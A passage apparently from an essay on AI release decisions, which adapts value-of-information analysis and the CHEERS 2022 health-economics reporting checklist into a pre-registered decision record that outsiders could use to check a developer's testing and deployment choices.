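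People who want to study a system indefinitely can do the same by leaving out the losses from delay. That omission alone would turn step four's most thorough evaluation from a loss of 10.3 units into an apparent gain of 10.6.

The criterion is still useful even though people can manipulate it, because people who decide by intuition can be just as biased, and their assumptions are harder to see. But the risk of manipulation limits how much an outsider should trust the answer. Hiring an outside assessor may not solve this problem. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might be able to block publication of bad results.

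### What the decision record should contain

Health economists already have a model for such a record. The *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* lists 28 items that a study should report. Kunst's *Standardised reporting of economic evaluations* describes an extended version for value-of-information analysis, which modifies seven of these items and adds six. The new items cover the existing evidence, the uncertainty in question, the proposed study, its cost, the data it would generate, and how the analyst calculated the value.

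Outsiders can use the checklist to grade published work. In the review of cell therapies, one researcher marked whether each study reported 28 criteria fully, partially or not at all, and a second checked the marks. A good grade shows that the reporting is complete, but the figures may still be wrong.

An AI developer could adapt the checklist to a release decision:

| What to record | What an outsider can check |
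|---|---|
| The available actions and who chooses between them | whether any result could change the decision |
| Each expert's probability of danger, with reasons | whether the developer ignored a higher or lower estimate |
| The loss from each mistake and who bears it | whether the developer counted harm to other people |
| The hazards tested and the probability left for others | what a pass does not cover |
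| The sensitivity and false-alarm rate, with evidence | how much a pass or flag should change the estimate |
| The price, the delay and any harm from testing | whether a cost is missing |
| The action planned after each result | whether the developer kept to the plan |
| The flip point for each figure | which assumptions deserve the most scrutiny |
| Every round run, including failed and abandoned ones | whether the developer retested until it got a pass |

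The developer should complete everything except the results before the test starts and give a dated copy to someone outside the company. Otherwise, it could adjust its estimates or its plan after seeing the results. It should date and explain any later change. Ziosi and colleagues note that some rules, including European ones, already require developers to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with deployment.

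The public version can leave out details that would help an attacker, while an independent reviewer sees the full record. The main figures usually don't need to be secret. Anyone can reproduce the 27.2 units from the 4% probability, the two losses, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, then replace a figure they doubt and see whether the developer should still have tested.
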